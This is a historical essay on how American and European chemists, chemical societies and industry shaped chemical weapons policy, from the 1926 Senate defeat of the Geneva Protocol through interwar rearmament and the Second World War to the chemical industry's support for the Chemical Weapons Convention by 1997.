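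Veterans were an even more useful ally, because nobody could doubt that they knew what gas was. About a dozen of their organisations petitioned the Senate. The online exhibition *U.S. Ratification Failure* describes their role as the most surprising part of the affair. The American Legion's legislative committee said that hundreds of thousands of men had learned from experience that gas was humane. An EBSCO reference article adds the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons to the list.

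Ordinary veterans may not have agreed with the Legion's leaders, who opposed the treaty. Hamilton Fish, a congressman who had helped write the preamble to the Legion's constitution, told the House in January 1927 that he could get 90 per cent of the members of any Legion post to vote for it. This was a boast, but the leaders had no count of members' views to disprove it. They could still present petitions to the Senate, and the treaty's supporters had organised very little.

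The administration's neglect of the treaty is the clearest part of the story. The War Department and the Navy were sympathetic, but the administration never got them to make the military case to senators. According to Meselson, it also did almost nothing to rally the public, although a survey for the American delegation at the Washington conference had found that most Americans favoured a ban. Coolidge did not mention the treaty in his annual message to Congress, two days before the debate. Senators who wanted expert advice got it from Wadsworth, the CWS and the ACS.

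Only five senators spoke. Borah opened by quoting General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France and headed a panel of the president's advisory committee. Pershing wanted gas abolished as "abhorrent to civilisation". (The Women's International League later misattributed this passage to the five-power experts at Washington, who had favoured keeping gas.) The next day Pershing wrote to Borah that he could not believe the country would fail to ratify, because scientists might discover gases that killed instantly and poisoned whole populations.

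Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania, a former artillery officer, argued most frankly that gas was a humane weapon. He asked senators to imagine a war with a Central American country whose peasants barely knew what the fighting was about. He said it would be more merciful to disable them temporarily with gas than to "blow them all over their cactus plants". He also called gas a "great chemical opportunity" for a manufacturing nation.

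Peasants were among the soldiers least likely to have gas masks, and the low death rates that Reed relied on came from armies that had them. Reed was also proposing to use gas on countries that the United States had just persuaded to give it up. The five Central American republics had signed a treaty in Washington in February 1923 that contained the same ban on gas.

Debate resumed on Monday 13 December after a weekend break. Joseph Ransdell of Louisiana, who spoke for the ACS and the chemical industry, hoped to see the treaty buried so deep that it would never come back. Wadsworth said that it was against human nature to expect a nation to deny itself a weapon that could save it. The treaty's backers saw that they could not reach a two-thirds majority and withdrew it without a vote. The speeches took up parts of three days, not the single day that EBSCO reports. The debate was still a small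 event, and Time's *The Senate* mentioned its opening in a single sentence, below an inquiry into corruption charges against a senator from Maine.

The Protocol went back to Borah's committee. In January 1927 Theodore Burton, who had led the delegation at Geneva, told the House that if the United States would not accept the ban, it should in fairness release Germany, Austria and Hungary from theirs. The Protocol stayed in committee until President Truman withdrew it in 1947.

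### Why the society did it

Historians agree on most of these events but emphasize different things. Daniel Jones, whose 1980 article covered American chemists and the Protocol, compared the affair to the danger President Eisenhower later warned of, that public policy could become the captive of a scientific and technological elite. Faith considers the elite less powerful. He finds that Fries saved his service and persuaded some people to accept war gases as insecticides or for riot control, but never overcame Americans' basic dislike of chemical weapons.

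These judgements are more compatible than they seem. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so with all 96 voting, 33 could block one. Fries and the ACS needed only to give a third of the Senate a respectable reason to vote no, which they could do without making gas popular, and few voters were likely to punish those senators for it. Hugh Slotten found that several major newspapers did not comment when American troops began using gas in 1918, which suggests that the public's dislike of it was widespread but shallow. Frances Harbour, who documented the veterans' petitions, asked whether the treaty had simply slipped through the cracks. Neglect describes the administration's conduct fairly well, but many people were also working to defeat the treaty.

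Many of the chemists who opposed the Protocol probably believed what they said. In 1925 the casualty figures persuaded even Staudinger, who had nothing to gain from the Chemical Warfare Service, that gas was no more inhumane than other weapons. James Conant, a future president of Harvard whose wartime group found an efficient way to make mustard gas, held a similar view. In his memoirs half a century later, when he had no laboratory budget to protect, he wrote that he still did not see why tearing a man open with a shell was better than attacking his lungs or skin.

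Sincere belief in the figures cannot explain the whole resolution, though. Someone who had looked only at death rates might conclude that gas was no worse than shells and still have no view on pacifists or on whether Congress would pay for research. The passages on those subjects came from the CWS's quarrels, and loyalty to former colleagues explains them much better.

In a 1975 study, Gilbert Whittemore examined the ideals of the chemists in the wartime laboratories. Some of their careers help explain why they did not see gas as a separate, shameful kind of chemistry. Lee Lewis, after whom the blister agent lewisite is named, had worked on cleaner water for public swimming pools. Robert Williams went from studying ricin, a poison from castor beans, to synthesising vitamin B1. A treaty condemning gas implied that part of such men's ordinary work had been criminal or close to it, and the profession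 had been proud of that work in 1918.

Money mattered too, but manufacturers probably had less to gain from selling gas than from the idea that the country needed a strong chemical industry for its defence, which helped them ask for protection against German dyes. The CWS, with only $1.2 million a year, could not make a large industry rich, but it was happy to promote this idea. In January 1925 the Chemical Warfare Bulletin urged its readers to see the military importance of nitrogen plants such as the one at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. The Women's International League feared that rejecting the treaty would draw huge amounts of capital into war chemicals. This probably didn't happen, at least not soon, since budgets were small in the following years.

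Loyalty and professional pride seem to best explain why the ACS acted so quickly and as a body, and belief in the humane argument made it easy. Belief alone might have produced a few articles like Haldane's. The society also had an organised group of veterans among its members and close ties to a threatened army service that was already campaigning.

American chemists who opposed the resolution are hard to find. The critics of gas whom Faith names are soldiers, a journalist, and peace, labour, women's and religious groups. The physician-scientists at Minnesota contradicted the CWS about chlorine, but on a medical question. No American chemist of Soddy's standing is known to have publicly answered the society with a refusal like his. Some members must have disagreed with the resolution, since so many other Americans did, and a member who disliked gas could stay away from Edgewood without telling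 anyone. The ACS officially opposed the Protocol until 1970.

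## Rearmament after the war, 1919 to 1945

The Americans who opposed the Geneva Protocol had correctly warned that other governments would not really give up gas. Every large power went on studying it while diplomats negotiated the ban and after they had signed it. This was legal for most countries because the Protocol banned only the use of gas. The Treaty of Versailles prohibited such work in Germany, so the German army and German chemists did it in secret.

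### Germany: pest control and factories abroad

During the war Haber's gas specialists had fumigated mills and granaries to protect food from insects. He expected the Allies to forbid military research, so he moved his institute's pharmacologists into a government institute for agriculture and forestry, where they passed as a laboratory of physiological zoology. He arranged for the army to secretly pay the running costs, and the staff tested poisons as both pesticides and weapons.

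Pest control made a good cover for chemical weapons work because it was real work that needed the same skills. According to Schummer, researchers under Haber's supervision developed Zyklon B in 1922. After Haber's death, the SS used this pesticide to murder people in the gas chambers of the Holocaust.

Haber worked with Hugo Stoltzenberg on building factories, which were harder to hide than laboratories. Stoltzenberg was a chemist who owned a chemical firm in Hamburg and had been blinded in one eye when a chlorine cylinder exploded. In the early 1920s he helped the Spanish government build a gas factory at La Marañosa, near Madrid, and then took a contract for another in the Soviet Union.

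He was indiscreet. According to *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, he lectured Spanish staff officers on attacking with gas and published the lectures in Hamburg from 1928 to 1930. In 1928 some of his phosgene escaped over the city. After that, Schmidt writes, foreign governments knew that Germany was flouting the treaty.

The army also needed somewhere to test weapons. From 1928 to 1933 about thirty Germans worked each year alongside a larger Soviet staff at Shikhani, near the Volga, in a project called Tomka. They studied how mustard gas behaved in heat and cold, tested experimental weapons filled with it, and worked on protective clothing and treatments for burns. Any German who talked about the project risked execution. Soviet scientists told SIPRI that the published history of this collaboration "does not correspond to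 facts", but a flat denial isn't convincing when the account of the site is detailed enough to include the one male nurse on the German staff.

Germany ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1929, while the tests at Tomka were under way. The tests broke the Treaty of Versailles but not the Protocol. Germans who knew about them saw them as a step towards being able to respond to a gas attack, which is the usual argument for preparedness.

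Willing chemists do not seem to have been hard to find in Germany. From 1926 the technical university in Berlin-Charlottenburg made small amounts of war gas for testing equipment, and chemists there and at Würzburg searched for new poisons. Lack of money and the indifference of senior officers held the programme back. In 1931 army planners considered proposing that Germany should not acquire gas weapons at all, even as a precaution. The large programme began only after 1934, under Hitler.

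### Porton Down and the language of defence

The British army opened an experimental station at Porton Down, in Wiltshire, in 1916. Almost all research there stopped after the armistice, and in 1920 an MP asked whether the government should close it. Winston Churchill told the Commons in June that it would stay open until the League of Nations had defined its attitude to gas. Lloyd George took the same position in November, after Soddy's letter.

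Schmidt found that ministers had not mentioned that in May the Cabinet had accepted the Holland Committee's advice to speed up gas research and reorganise Porton. The committee, a group of military and civilian experts, also thought it impossible to separate defensive from offensive research.

From the Washington conference until about 1936, ministers publicly described Porton's experiments as purely defensive, and said that the army made only enough gas for these experiments and did not train soldiers to use it. The claims about manufacture and training may have been true, but the research was probably not purely defensive, at least by the mid-1930s. SIPRI points out that the weapons Britain had in 1939 were considerably more sophisticated than those of 1918, so work on them must have started some time earlier.

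Some of the offensive work took place overseas, partly to keep it from public attention, in Schmidt's view. In 1929 the British set up a chemical warfare research establishment at Rawalpindi, then in India. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility, experimenters there exposed hundreds of Indian soldiers to mustard gas to find the right dose for the battlefield. Many suffered severe burns, and nobody kept track of later illnesses. Officials in Britain worried about their reputation at the Geneva disarmament talks, so until war broke out in 1939 they prohibited tests in which people breathed toxic substances.

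The Holland Committee wanted scientists of "high standing" and proposed to attract them with good salaries, secure jobs, pensions and the right to publish. This worked, and by Schmidt's figures Porton's scientific staff grew from 23 in 1922 to 51 in 1925, 120 in 1936–37 and 152 in 1938. The word "defence" probably helped, since a physiologist could join to protect people from gas without deciding what he thought of gas as a weapon. But many scientists did not need that reassurance, and wartime colleagues who had gone back to universities stayed in touch with the station for decades.

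Porton was also cheap. The whole British research programme cost £121,310 in 1935–36, of which Porton received £87,000. The American Chemical Warfare Service (CWS) had a budget of about $1.2 million a year and roughly 500 soldiers. In the early 1930s it had 1,240 people in all.

American policy on gas warfare changed more often than the budget did. In June 1922, after the Washington treaty, the War Department forbade the CWS to develop, buy or teach offensive gas warfare. At the end of 1934, the army and navy's joint planning board authorised the use of gas from the first day of a war, except where a treaty forbade it. SIPRI found no record of why. President Franklin Roosevelt hated gas, and in 1937 he vetoed a bill that would have renamed the CWS the "Chemical Corps".

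Britain, which had ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1930, entered the Second World War in 1939 with about 500 tons of poison gas. The United States, whose Senate had refused to ratify it in 1926, entered in 1941 with about the same amount. The American Chemical Society had said that ratification would cripple American preparations, but it is hard to see what difference the treaty made to either country's stocks, which depended more on tight budgets and sceptical generals.

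### Morocco, Ethiopia and China

Armies used gas between the wars, mostly against people who had no gas of their own. Spanish aircraft bombed northern Morocco with mustard gas and other lethal chemicals from 1923 to 1926, during a revolt in the Rif mountains, and Stoltzenberg's factory supplied some of the gas. Schummer lists Britain's 1920 campaign in Iraq as another likely case, but it's safer to treat it as unproven.

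Italy used mustard gas in Libya in 1928, and on a much larger scale in Ethiopia from December 1935. The law on the Ethiopian attacks was unusually clear because both countries were bound by the Geneva Protocol. Italy had ratified it in 1928 without reservations, and Ethiopia about a month before the first reported attacks. Red Cross doctors documented the injuries, and Emperor Haile Selassie protested to the League of Nations. The League's sanctions did not stop the attacks, and Italy won the war in May 1936.

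Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* dates the army's secret gas production on the island of Ōkunoshima to 1929. The emperor ordered gas weapons deployed to China. SIPRI adds that commanders there needed no high-level authorisation to use gas, and they seem to have used it routinely. China complained to the League in 1937 and again in 1938, with documents, but the League did little more than repeat that the civilised world had condemned gas.

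Nobody went to prison for the gas attacks in China. After the war an American prosecutor in Tokyo, Thomas Morrow, collected witnesses and records of 26,968 Chinese gas casualties, 2,086 of them fatal. Meanwhile, a CWS officer was conducting his own interviews. The service wanted to keep developing gas, and a conviction for using it could have made that harder. In May 1946 nearly all of Morrow's evidence was cut from the prosecution's brief. The revised text included a warning that General Tōjō, the wartime prime minister, had asked about the atomic bomb when an interrogator questioned him about gas.

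Chemists said little about these wars, and there is no well-known protest by a chemical society against the gas attacks in Morocco, Ethiopia or China. Armies were paying many of the people who knew most about gas. The Italian army directed gas research in several university laboratories, and the Japanese army gave a few contracts to chemists and toxicologists at Tokyo, Osaka and other universities.

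Chemists' silence in Fascist Italy or wartime Japan proves little, because speaking out there was dangerous. Silence in Britain and the United States is harder to excuse. The Cambridge scientists who tested gas-proof rooms in the 1930s were worried about British families, who never needed the rooms. Stoltzenberg went on working as a chemist in several countries and sold his Hamburg laboratory in 1969, aged about 86.

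### How an insecticide chemist's discovery reached the army

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides in 1936 when he came across the compound later called tabun. Sarin followed two years later. Both are nerve agents, which block the enzyme that clears away a chemical signal after a nerve has used it, so the muscles stay contracted and the victim soon dies. Schummer is understandably suspicious, writing that the company's chemists were "allegedly" seeking insecticides, but the official story is quite plausible because insects depend on the same enzyme.

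The army first learned of Schrader's discovery, tabun, through a 1935 decree that required academic and industrial researchers to send samples of any highly toxic material they found to the army's gas laboratory in Spandau, a district of Berlin. The army's weapons office then developed the compound for war. Schrader later denied taking part in this stage, and former members of the office agreed with him. He had an obvious reason to deny it after 1945, but they had less reason to take the responsibility on themselves, and SIPRI found no published record that contradicts them.

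Scientists cannot always stop a weapon by refusing to work on it. Max Born could refuse to join Haber's gas programme because he was offered a post in it. Schrader was doing civilian work, and the law turned his result into a military one. To keep it from the army, he would have had to hide it, at some risk, or never have gone into insecticides.

Other chemists had more choice. Richard Kuhn, a Nobel laureate and president of the German Chemical Society, started a programme of chemical weapons research and in 1944 discovered soman, which is more toxic still. IG Farben subsidiaries built and ran many of the army's gas factories. A tabun plant at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, opened in 1942. Britain was still disposing of captured tabun bombs in the mid-1950s, when it sank 13,000 tons of them at sea.

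### How close the Allies came

Allied intelligence had almost no idea that nerve agents existed, but Allied leaders seriously considered using the gases they did have. Schmidt argues that historians have given these leaders too much credit for restraint.

His best evidence is a minute that Churchill, by then prime minister, sent to his Chiefs of Staff on 6 July 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London. Churchill was prepared to use gas if Britain's survival depended on it, or if it would shorten the war by a year. He wrote that it might be weeks or months before he asked them to "drench Germany with poison gas", but he wanted the matter studied in cold blood by sensible people, not by "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". He called moral objections absurd, arguing that everybody had used gas in the last war, that bombing cities had once been forbidden too, and that it was "simply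 a question of fashion changing", as with the length of women's skirts.

The Chiefs of Staff outlined a gas attack in which bombers would drop phosgene on 1,000 tactical targets or 20 German cities, and mustard gas on 1,500 tactical targets or 60 cities, but they advised against it. They warned that gas would slow the Allied armies in France and endanger the local population. The Germans would retaliate against London, and the public might resent a danger that its own government could have avoided. The Chiefs also feared for Allied prisoners of war. General Hastings Ismay, Churchill's military adviser, thought Hitler would find it easier to control a gassed population than a democratic government would. Churchill was not convinced, but he dropped the idea.

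Churchill was clearly willing to use gas, but he asked for a study, and when his advisers said no, he accepted their answer within weeks. Britain probably came closer to using gas in the summer of 1940, when it expected an invasion. SIPRI cites evidence that the British would have used it on a German force that had gained a foothold on the beaches, although they had far less gas then.

The Americans considered using gas again in 1945, after heavy losses on Iwo Jima and Okinawa. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, favoured using it against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. The CWS estimated that bombing Japan with gas could cause five or ten million casualties. Frederic Brown, who worked from the American policy documents, strongly doubted the popular story that Roosevelt personally vetoed a gas attack on Iwo Jima. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* also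 rejects the simple view that the United States would use gas only to retaliate. American conduct at times conflicted with declared policy, and that policy depended heavily on the country's allies.

### Why the European powers held back

Historians have offered at least four explanations for why the European powers did not use gas against each other in battle: lack of readiness, fear of retaliation, military distaste and a moral taboo.

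Edward Spiers, a historian of chemical weapons, considers lack of readiness a principal reason gas was so little used in the Second World War. This explanation fits the start of the war well. Most figures in this table come from SIPRI, and the British total comes from Schmidt.

| Country | Tons of gas on entering the war | Tons made by 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12,000 | about 70,000 |
| Britain | about 500 | about 55,000 |
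| United States | about 500 | about 135,000 |

Even Germany was not ready for gas warfare in 1939. It had put only a small part of its gas into weapons and lacked enough protective equipment for its troops. SIPRI estimates that no country was equipped to use gas except as a last resort until 1941 or 1942.

After that, unreadiness explains less each year. Schmidt thinks it would not have stopped the Allies at any point if they had been desperate enough. Yet he doubts they could have delivered the blow described to Churchill in 1944, and suggests the Chiefs may have exaggerated their strength to Churchill while arguing against using it. If so, readiness still mattered a little, even late in the war.

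There is no sign that scientists kept gas out of the war by refusing to prepare for it, although if Spiers is right, they could in principle have done so. Porton's staff grew more than sixfold between 1922 and 1938, and the German army's problem in the 1920s was a lack of money. The countries were unready because their governments had not paid for more preparation.

The best evidence that fear of retaliation discouraged the use of gas comes from Japan, whose army used it freely against the Chinese but deliberately avoided using it against American or British troops. The main difference between these enemies was their ability to retaliate. Morocco and Ethiopia fit the same pattern. Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote after the war that Germany had a vital interest in nobody using gas, because it could not catch up with its enemies.

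This fear was partly mistaken. German specialists believed they were at least fifteen years behind, when they alone had nerve agents. The mistake did not weaken the deterrent, but by the autumn of 1944 some Nazi leaders no longer cared about retaliation, and Robert Ley and Joseph Goebbels urged Hitler to use the new gas. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, said he diverted raw materials from the gas factories to prevent this, but he said so at his own war crimes trial, so his account may be unreliable.

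The explanation most favorable to the gas chemists is that fear of retaliation kept gas off the battlefield. If it is right, the people at Porton and Edgewood did more to prevent gas warfare than Soddy did, because their work made the threat believable. That threat did not protect the Ethiopians. Chemists on several sides also worked for years to produce a standoff that would have been unnecessary if none of them had started, and the same work gave Hitler tabun.

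**Military distaste.** Brown emphasised that armies had never really made gas part of how they fought, and SIPRI largely follows him. Much of the military's distaste for gas was practical. An attack could need ten or twenty times as much gas if the weather changed. German victories in 1939 and 1940 depended on speed, and contaminated ground would have hindered Germany's own tanks. The German army's gas school taught its students almost nothing about attacking with gas. Speer recalled that when Hitler hinted in late 1944 that gas might stop the Soviet advance, none of the generals spoke up in agreement.

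On this account, the norms that mattered were those of soldiers, who resisted gas, while scientists often promoted it. The CWS spent two decades trying to persuade the rest of the American army to accept gas. Ley, a chemist by profession, pressed hard for nerve agents in 1944.

The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the other explanations leave out a moral taboo. Explosives and incendiaries also killed civilians in enormous numbers, and fear of retaliation did not keep them out of the Second World War. Governments thought they needed a special reason to use gas, and Price traces this to the Hague declaration, which banned gas shells before anyone had a useful one. Catherine Jefferson and her co-authors, in a 2007 study that Schmidt cites, put less weight on popular disgust than on governments reasserting international law after Ypres.

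The taboo may also have contributed to some of the other causes. Hostile public opinion in 1921 and 1922 led the War Department to stop offensive work, which left the Americans less prepared. Roosevelt's aversion to gas restrained his planners. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all promised to observe the Protocol if their enemies did.

Churchill plainly felt no taboo, and the British Chiefs of Staff could reject gas on military grounds alone. Both facts count against the theory of a taboo, but the attacks on Moroccans, Ethiopians and Chinese look like a bigger problem. Price answers that people thought of the ban as a rule among "civilised" nations, so breaking it in a colony felt different. His answer matches the British manual of military law, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because the people Europeans called uncivilised were nearly always those who could not retaliate.

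The war against Japan in 1945 comes closest to a test of what kept countries from using gas. Japan had made only about 7,500 tons of it and could hardly have reached American cities, and American propaganda had portrayed the Japanese as uncivilised. If only fear of retaliation and racial contempt had mattered, the United States might have used gas on Okinawa. It didn't, which suggests that something else held it back. But American leaders were becoming less opposed to using gas as the invasion of Japan approached, and the atomic bomb ended the war before they had to decide.

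Fear of retaliation is probably the strongest explanation for why gas was not used in Europe from 1942 onwards, while unreadiness mattered more before that. The taboo against gas seems to have worked mainly by keeping budgets small and making politicians hesitate. Scientists helped create the taboo. Woker and Sahlbom spread it, and Soddy and Boycott lent it respectability. But the largest organisation of chemists in the United States had fought the treaty that expressed it, so if the taboo did protect soldiers in the Second World War, the chemical profession contributed little to that protection.

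The victors acted as if fear of retaliation alone explained the restraint in using gas during the war. American and Soviet forces found nerve agents in occupied Germany, and the two countries began an arms race in them. The British also started their own nerve agent work, and moved their pilot plant from a crowded industrial town in Lancashire to a remote part of the Cornish coast.

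## How American chemists and their industry changed sides, 1970 to 1997

The American Chemical Society (ACS) dropped its opposition to the Geneva Protocol in September 1970, 45 years after resolving to fight the treaty. By then almost a hundred countries had joined, and the United States was the only major power that had not. The United States was also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and most governments that had stated a view thought the Protocol banned both.

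### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

In the Second World War American forces had more than a million pounds of tear gas, much of it loaded into grenades and shells, but never used any of it against the enemy. Leman and Meselson's *Gas Warfare and the Geneva Protocol* (1972) describes how this restraint ended in Vietnam. The first use of gas there caused a public outcry, and in March 1965 Secretary of State Dean Rusk promised that the army would use it only in "situations analogous to riot control". The gas was meant to save civilians whom enemy fighters were using as shields. The enemy rarely used civilians this way, but soldiers found that gas was effective at driving people out of cover and into gunfire. "It flushes out Charlie," a general told a House committee in 1969. American use of tear gas peaked that year at more than six million pounds.

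Tear gas had a better claim to be humane than any other war gas, and Haldane had called it the most humane weapon ever invented. But soldiers used it along with their guns, not instead of them. An army study of April 1973 found that it had not prevented civilian casualties in populated areas, although its supporters had widely advertised it for that purpose. Meselson quoted the study in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). Herbert York, who had directed the Pentagon's research under President Eisenhower, had once believed that non-lethal chemicals might make war more humane. He took this back in May 1970, when he released the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Statement on Chemical Warfare*.

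American aircraft also sprayed herbicides to kill crops and strip the forest that hid enemy troops. The best known, Agent Orange, contained dioxin, a highly toxic impurity.

In January 1966, 19 Harvard faculty members and ten other Boston-area scientists told the government that chemical warfare in Vietnam was immoral, as *Harvard Scientists Attack Use of Chemical Weapons* reported. The next year, about 5,000 scientists signed a petition to President Johnson. In February 1970, The Harvard Crimson's *'Cliffe President Supports Petition Against Gas War* reported on another petition, which asked the Senate to ratify the Protocol on the understanding that it applied to irritant gases and anti-plant chemicals.

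The security argument probably counted most in Washington. In September 1969 Meselson pointed out that a light aircraft could carry enough disease germs to kill people over several thousand square miles, and that such weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones. He argued that the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, would lose nothing by giving up germ weapons, and that its interest was in keeping other countries from acquiring them. He made a similar case about nerve agents, which he said would help a guerrilla with a mortar far more than the army fighting him.

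Two months later President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and promised not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. The promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides. It isn't clear how much Meselson influenced Nixon, but Meselson certainly had access. In July 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thanked "Matt" for a thought-provoking letter on the Protocol, and the papers filed with the reply include a draft statement for the president (Kissinger 1972).

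Other governments were less willing to make an exception for Vietnam. In December 1969 the United Nations General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to declare that international law prohibited using any chemical in war for its toxic effects on people, animals or plants. Only Australia and Portugal voted with the United States. In testimony printed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *U.S. Chemical Warfare Policy* (1974), Meselson said the United States had never been so isolated on an important UN vote.

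### 1970: the society follows the president

President Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate on 19 August 1970. His secretary of state added that, as the United States understood it, the treaty did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The ACS's Board of Directors voted to support ratification on 13 September, and its Council did the same on 15 September. Alan Nixon (1973), a later president of the society, quoted the resolution in full. It supports "the recent action of the President of the United States" and replaces the resolution of 3 August 1925.

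The society was plainly following the government, but it described the change as the result of long thought. In September 1974 its president, Bernard Friedman, told the White House that the society had reversed its position "after serious study over a period of years". According to the resolution, the Board and Council had also "thoroughly considered" the Protocol at their Chicago meeting, but the Board voted on the meeting's first day. Any earlier study produced no public change until the U.S. president had acted.

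The resolution does not mention tear gas or herbicides. Charles Price (1974), the society's president in 1965, took it as support for Nixon's proposal, including its exception for those weapons. The omission made the vote easy, because members could endorse a famous treaty without criticising anything the army was doing in Vietnam.

The American Chemical Society did not always follow presidents. In 1926 it lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, which Coolidge supported, but its ties to the army's gas service were much closer then. By 1970 the society had more than 100,000 members, few of whom are likely to have made gas in 1918.

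It is unclear who proposed the resolution. Byron Riegel, the society's president that year, reported it to the Senate on the day the Council passed it, but he may not have proposed it.

### 1973: the society goes further

The second step began in early 1973, when the society's Committee on Chemistry and Public Affairs met several times in private to discuss whether the 1970 resolution had gone far enough. According to Alan Nixon, it did so mainly because of the exception for tear gas and herbicides. The committee reviewed Senator William Fulbright's letter of April 1971, which asked the president, on behalf of the Foreign Relations Committee, to reconsider the exception. It then recommended that the society endorse Senate Resolution 48, Hubert Humphrey's call for ratification without qualification. The Board agreed on 1 June with one dissent, and the Council agreed on 28 August.

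So a standing policy committee started the push, and the leadership willingly supported it. In March 1974 the American Chemical Society's president told Meselson that its officers and directors were "practically unanimously" in favour.

Radical chemists had also been putting pressure on the committee. They belonged to the group behind the magazine Science for the People and first came to an ACS meeting in Boston in April 1972. According to Science for the People's *SESPA at American Chemical Society Meeting* (1972), enough members signed a petition on the society's stance towards the Defense Department to bring it before the Council. A reporter told the group that the FBI had given the society most of their names and warned it to expect disruption.

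That August, in New York, they presented the committee with five demands, listed in Science for the People's *American Chemical Society Actions* (1973). They wanted the society to condemn chemical warfare, especially in Southeast Asia, and to declare it unethical for chemists to work on any project the Defense Department funded. Officials avoided a direct answer, saying that the terms were controversial, the staff was overstretched, or somebody else was looking into it.

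Within a year the society had adopted a mild version of the demand about chemical warfare. The radicals may deserve some credit, because the committee took up the Protocol only months after hearing them. But Alan Nixon's letter does not mention them, and they considered their own efforts through official channels futile. The senators' objections explain the committee's interest at least as well. The radicals also handed out 500 questionnaires in New York, and most of the 234 people who replied disagreed that a professional society should stay out of politics. This is weak evidence about chemists in general, since those who disliked the group had little reason to reply.

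Nobody in authority took up the demand about military funding. The society's new position concerned what armies should do in war and did not require members to turn down contracts.

In 1973 the society took its position before President Nixon, whose administration still defended the exception, but after almost everyone else who had taken an interest, including the UN majority of 1969 and the Senate committee. Even the secretary of state, William Rogers, had urged Nixon to stop using herbicides in Vietnam immediately so that the Senate would ratify, in a State Department memorandum of February 1971, *The Geneva Protocol*. The society's Board voted two months after the last American combat troops had left Vietnam. It took more courage for scientists to criticise their own country's army in 1966, in the middle of the war.

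### The compromise of 1974

The society then lobbied for the treaty almost as seriously as it had once lobbied against it. Price testified to a House subcommittee in May 1974 and to the Senate in December, and Friedman asked to meet President Gerald Ford. The society's members still heard the other side when an army colonel gave a speech to the society entitled "Chemical Weapons—A Necessary Deterrent" on 1 April 1974. He presumably gave it in Los Angeles, where the society had planned a symposium on these weapons for that spring and had passed its resolution in 1925.

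The deadlock in the Senate ended that December. As Iklé, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, reminded the senators, every other militarily important country had already joined. The administration kept its reading of the Protocol but gave up most of the disputed uses as a matter of national policy:

- It would not be the first to use herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around its own bases.
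- It would use tear gas first only in defence and to save lives, for example to control rioting prisoners or rescue downed aircrews.

Soldiers could no longer use tear gas to attack bunkers or suppress fire around a helicopter landing zone. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Ford signed the ratification on 22 January 1975 and put the policy into an executive order on 8 April.

Price thought the policy reasonable and the remaining exception pointless. In a letter from the American Chemical Society to Fulbright, he noted that the policy ruled out almost everything American forces had done with these chemicals in Vietnam. He wondered, as Humphrey had, whether the administration was really protecting the officers who had authorised those uses. The administration did not give way on this point.

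The senators who had held up the treaty for four years deserve most of the credit for the compromise. The chemists' support helped them a little. More usefully, it meant that a senator who disliked the treaty could no longer cite the country's largest chemical society against it, as Ransdell had done in 1926.

### Why companies would not supply binary weapons

The chemical industry changed its position later than the society did, and changed it more. In the 1960s the industry was still lobbying against the Protocol and for more spending on chemical warfare. By 1990 companies were refusing to sell the army what it needed to make nerve agents.

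The army wanted binary weapons. A binary shell or bomb holds two chemicals in separate containers, each much less poisonous than the nerve agent they form when they mix on the way to the target. This makes the weapon safer to store and move, and ordinary chemical companies can make the ingredients. In 1982 the army was looking for a firm to make an ingredient called QL, which reacts with sulphur to form the nerve agent VX. In 1990 it needed thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical, to make an ingredient for another binary weapon, but Occidental Chemical refused to sell it any. The government tried to force the company to sell, then gave up. In May 1990 it offered to stop making binary weapons as part of an agreement with the Soviet Union.

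The Cold War was ending, so the government might well have made that offer anyway. Still, this is a rare case in which a refusal obstructed a chemical weapon. When Soddy turned down the War Office in 1920, it could ask another chemist. Few American companies made thionyl chloride, so a refusal by one of them mattered much more. But company executives made the decision to refuse, so the episode is weak evidence of what their chemists would have done.

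Concern for its public image probably explains much of the industry's change. In 1966 and 1967 students held hundreds of demonstrations against recruiters from Dow, which made napalm. Veterans later sued the makers of Agent Orange, and seven companies settled in 1984. Monsanto's share was the largest, at 46 per cent, or about $83 million. That December, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. An industry with this record has good reason to accept an expensive rule if it repairs the industry's reputation and protects its long-term profits.

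The industry could also afford to give up the work. In the early 1960s it probably earned about $37 million a year from military research on chemical and biological weapons, equal to about 0.13 per cent of its total output of $27.7 billion.

Consistent with this explanation, Monsanto vice president Will Carpenter led the industry's work on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty that governments were negotiating in Geneva. In a letter printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Chemical Manufacturers Association said that its members had travelled to Geneva for five years to advise negotiators, and that its companies had hosted five trial inspections. Carpenter also joined the advisory committee of Meselson's bulletin on the treaty, as his letter of March 1990 shows.

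But companies had other reasons to support the CWC, including trade. The treaty restricts sales of certain chemicals to countries outside it. The association's president, Fred Webber, warned the Senate that the United States could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" if it failed to ratify, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) said the treaty might eventually loosen American export controls, a strong incentive for the industry. Trade explains the 1997 lobbying well, but it cannot explain why Occidental turned down a customer in 1990, when no such treaty was in force.

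Companies that expected a treaty anyway also had a reason to help write it. They mainly feared that foreign inspectors would learn trade secrets, and they could influence the rules by advising the negotiators and hosting trial inspections.

The industry was also partly following the government. The United States had presented a draft treaty in 1984, and George H. W. Bush pressed for a ban as vice president and then as president. But the same government was trying to buy ingredients for nerve agents. Reputation seems to best explain the refusals, while trade and the chance to shape the inspections explain much of the industry's work on the treaty.

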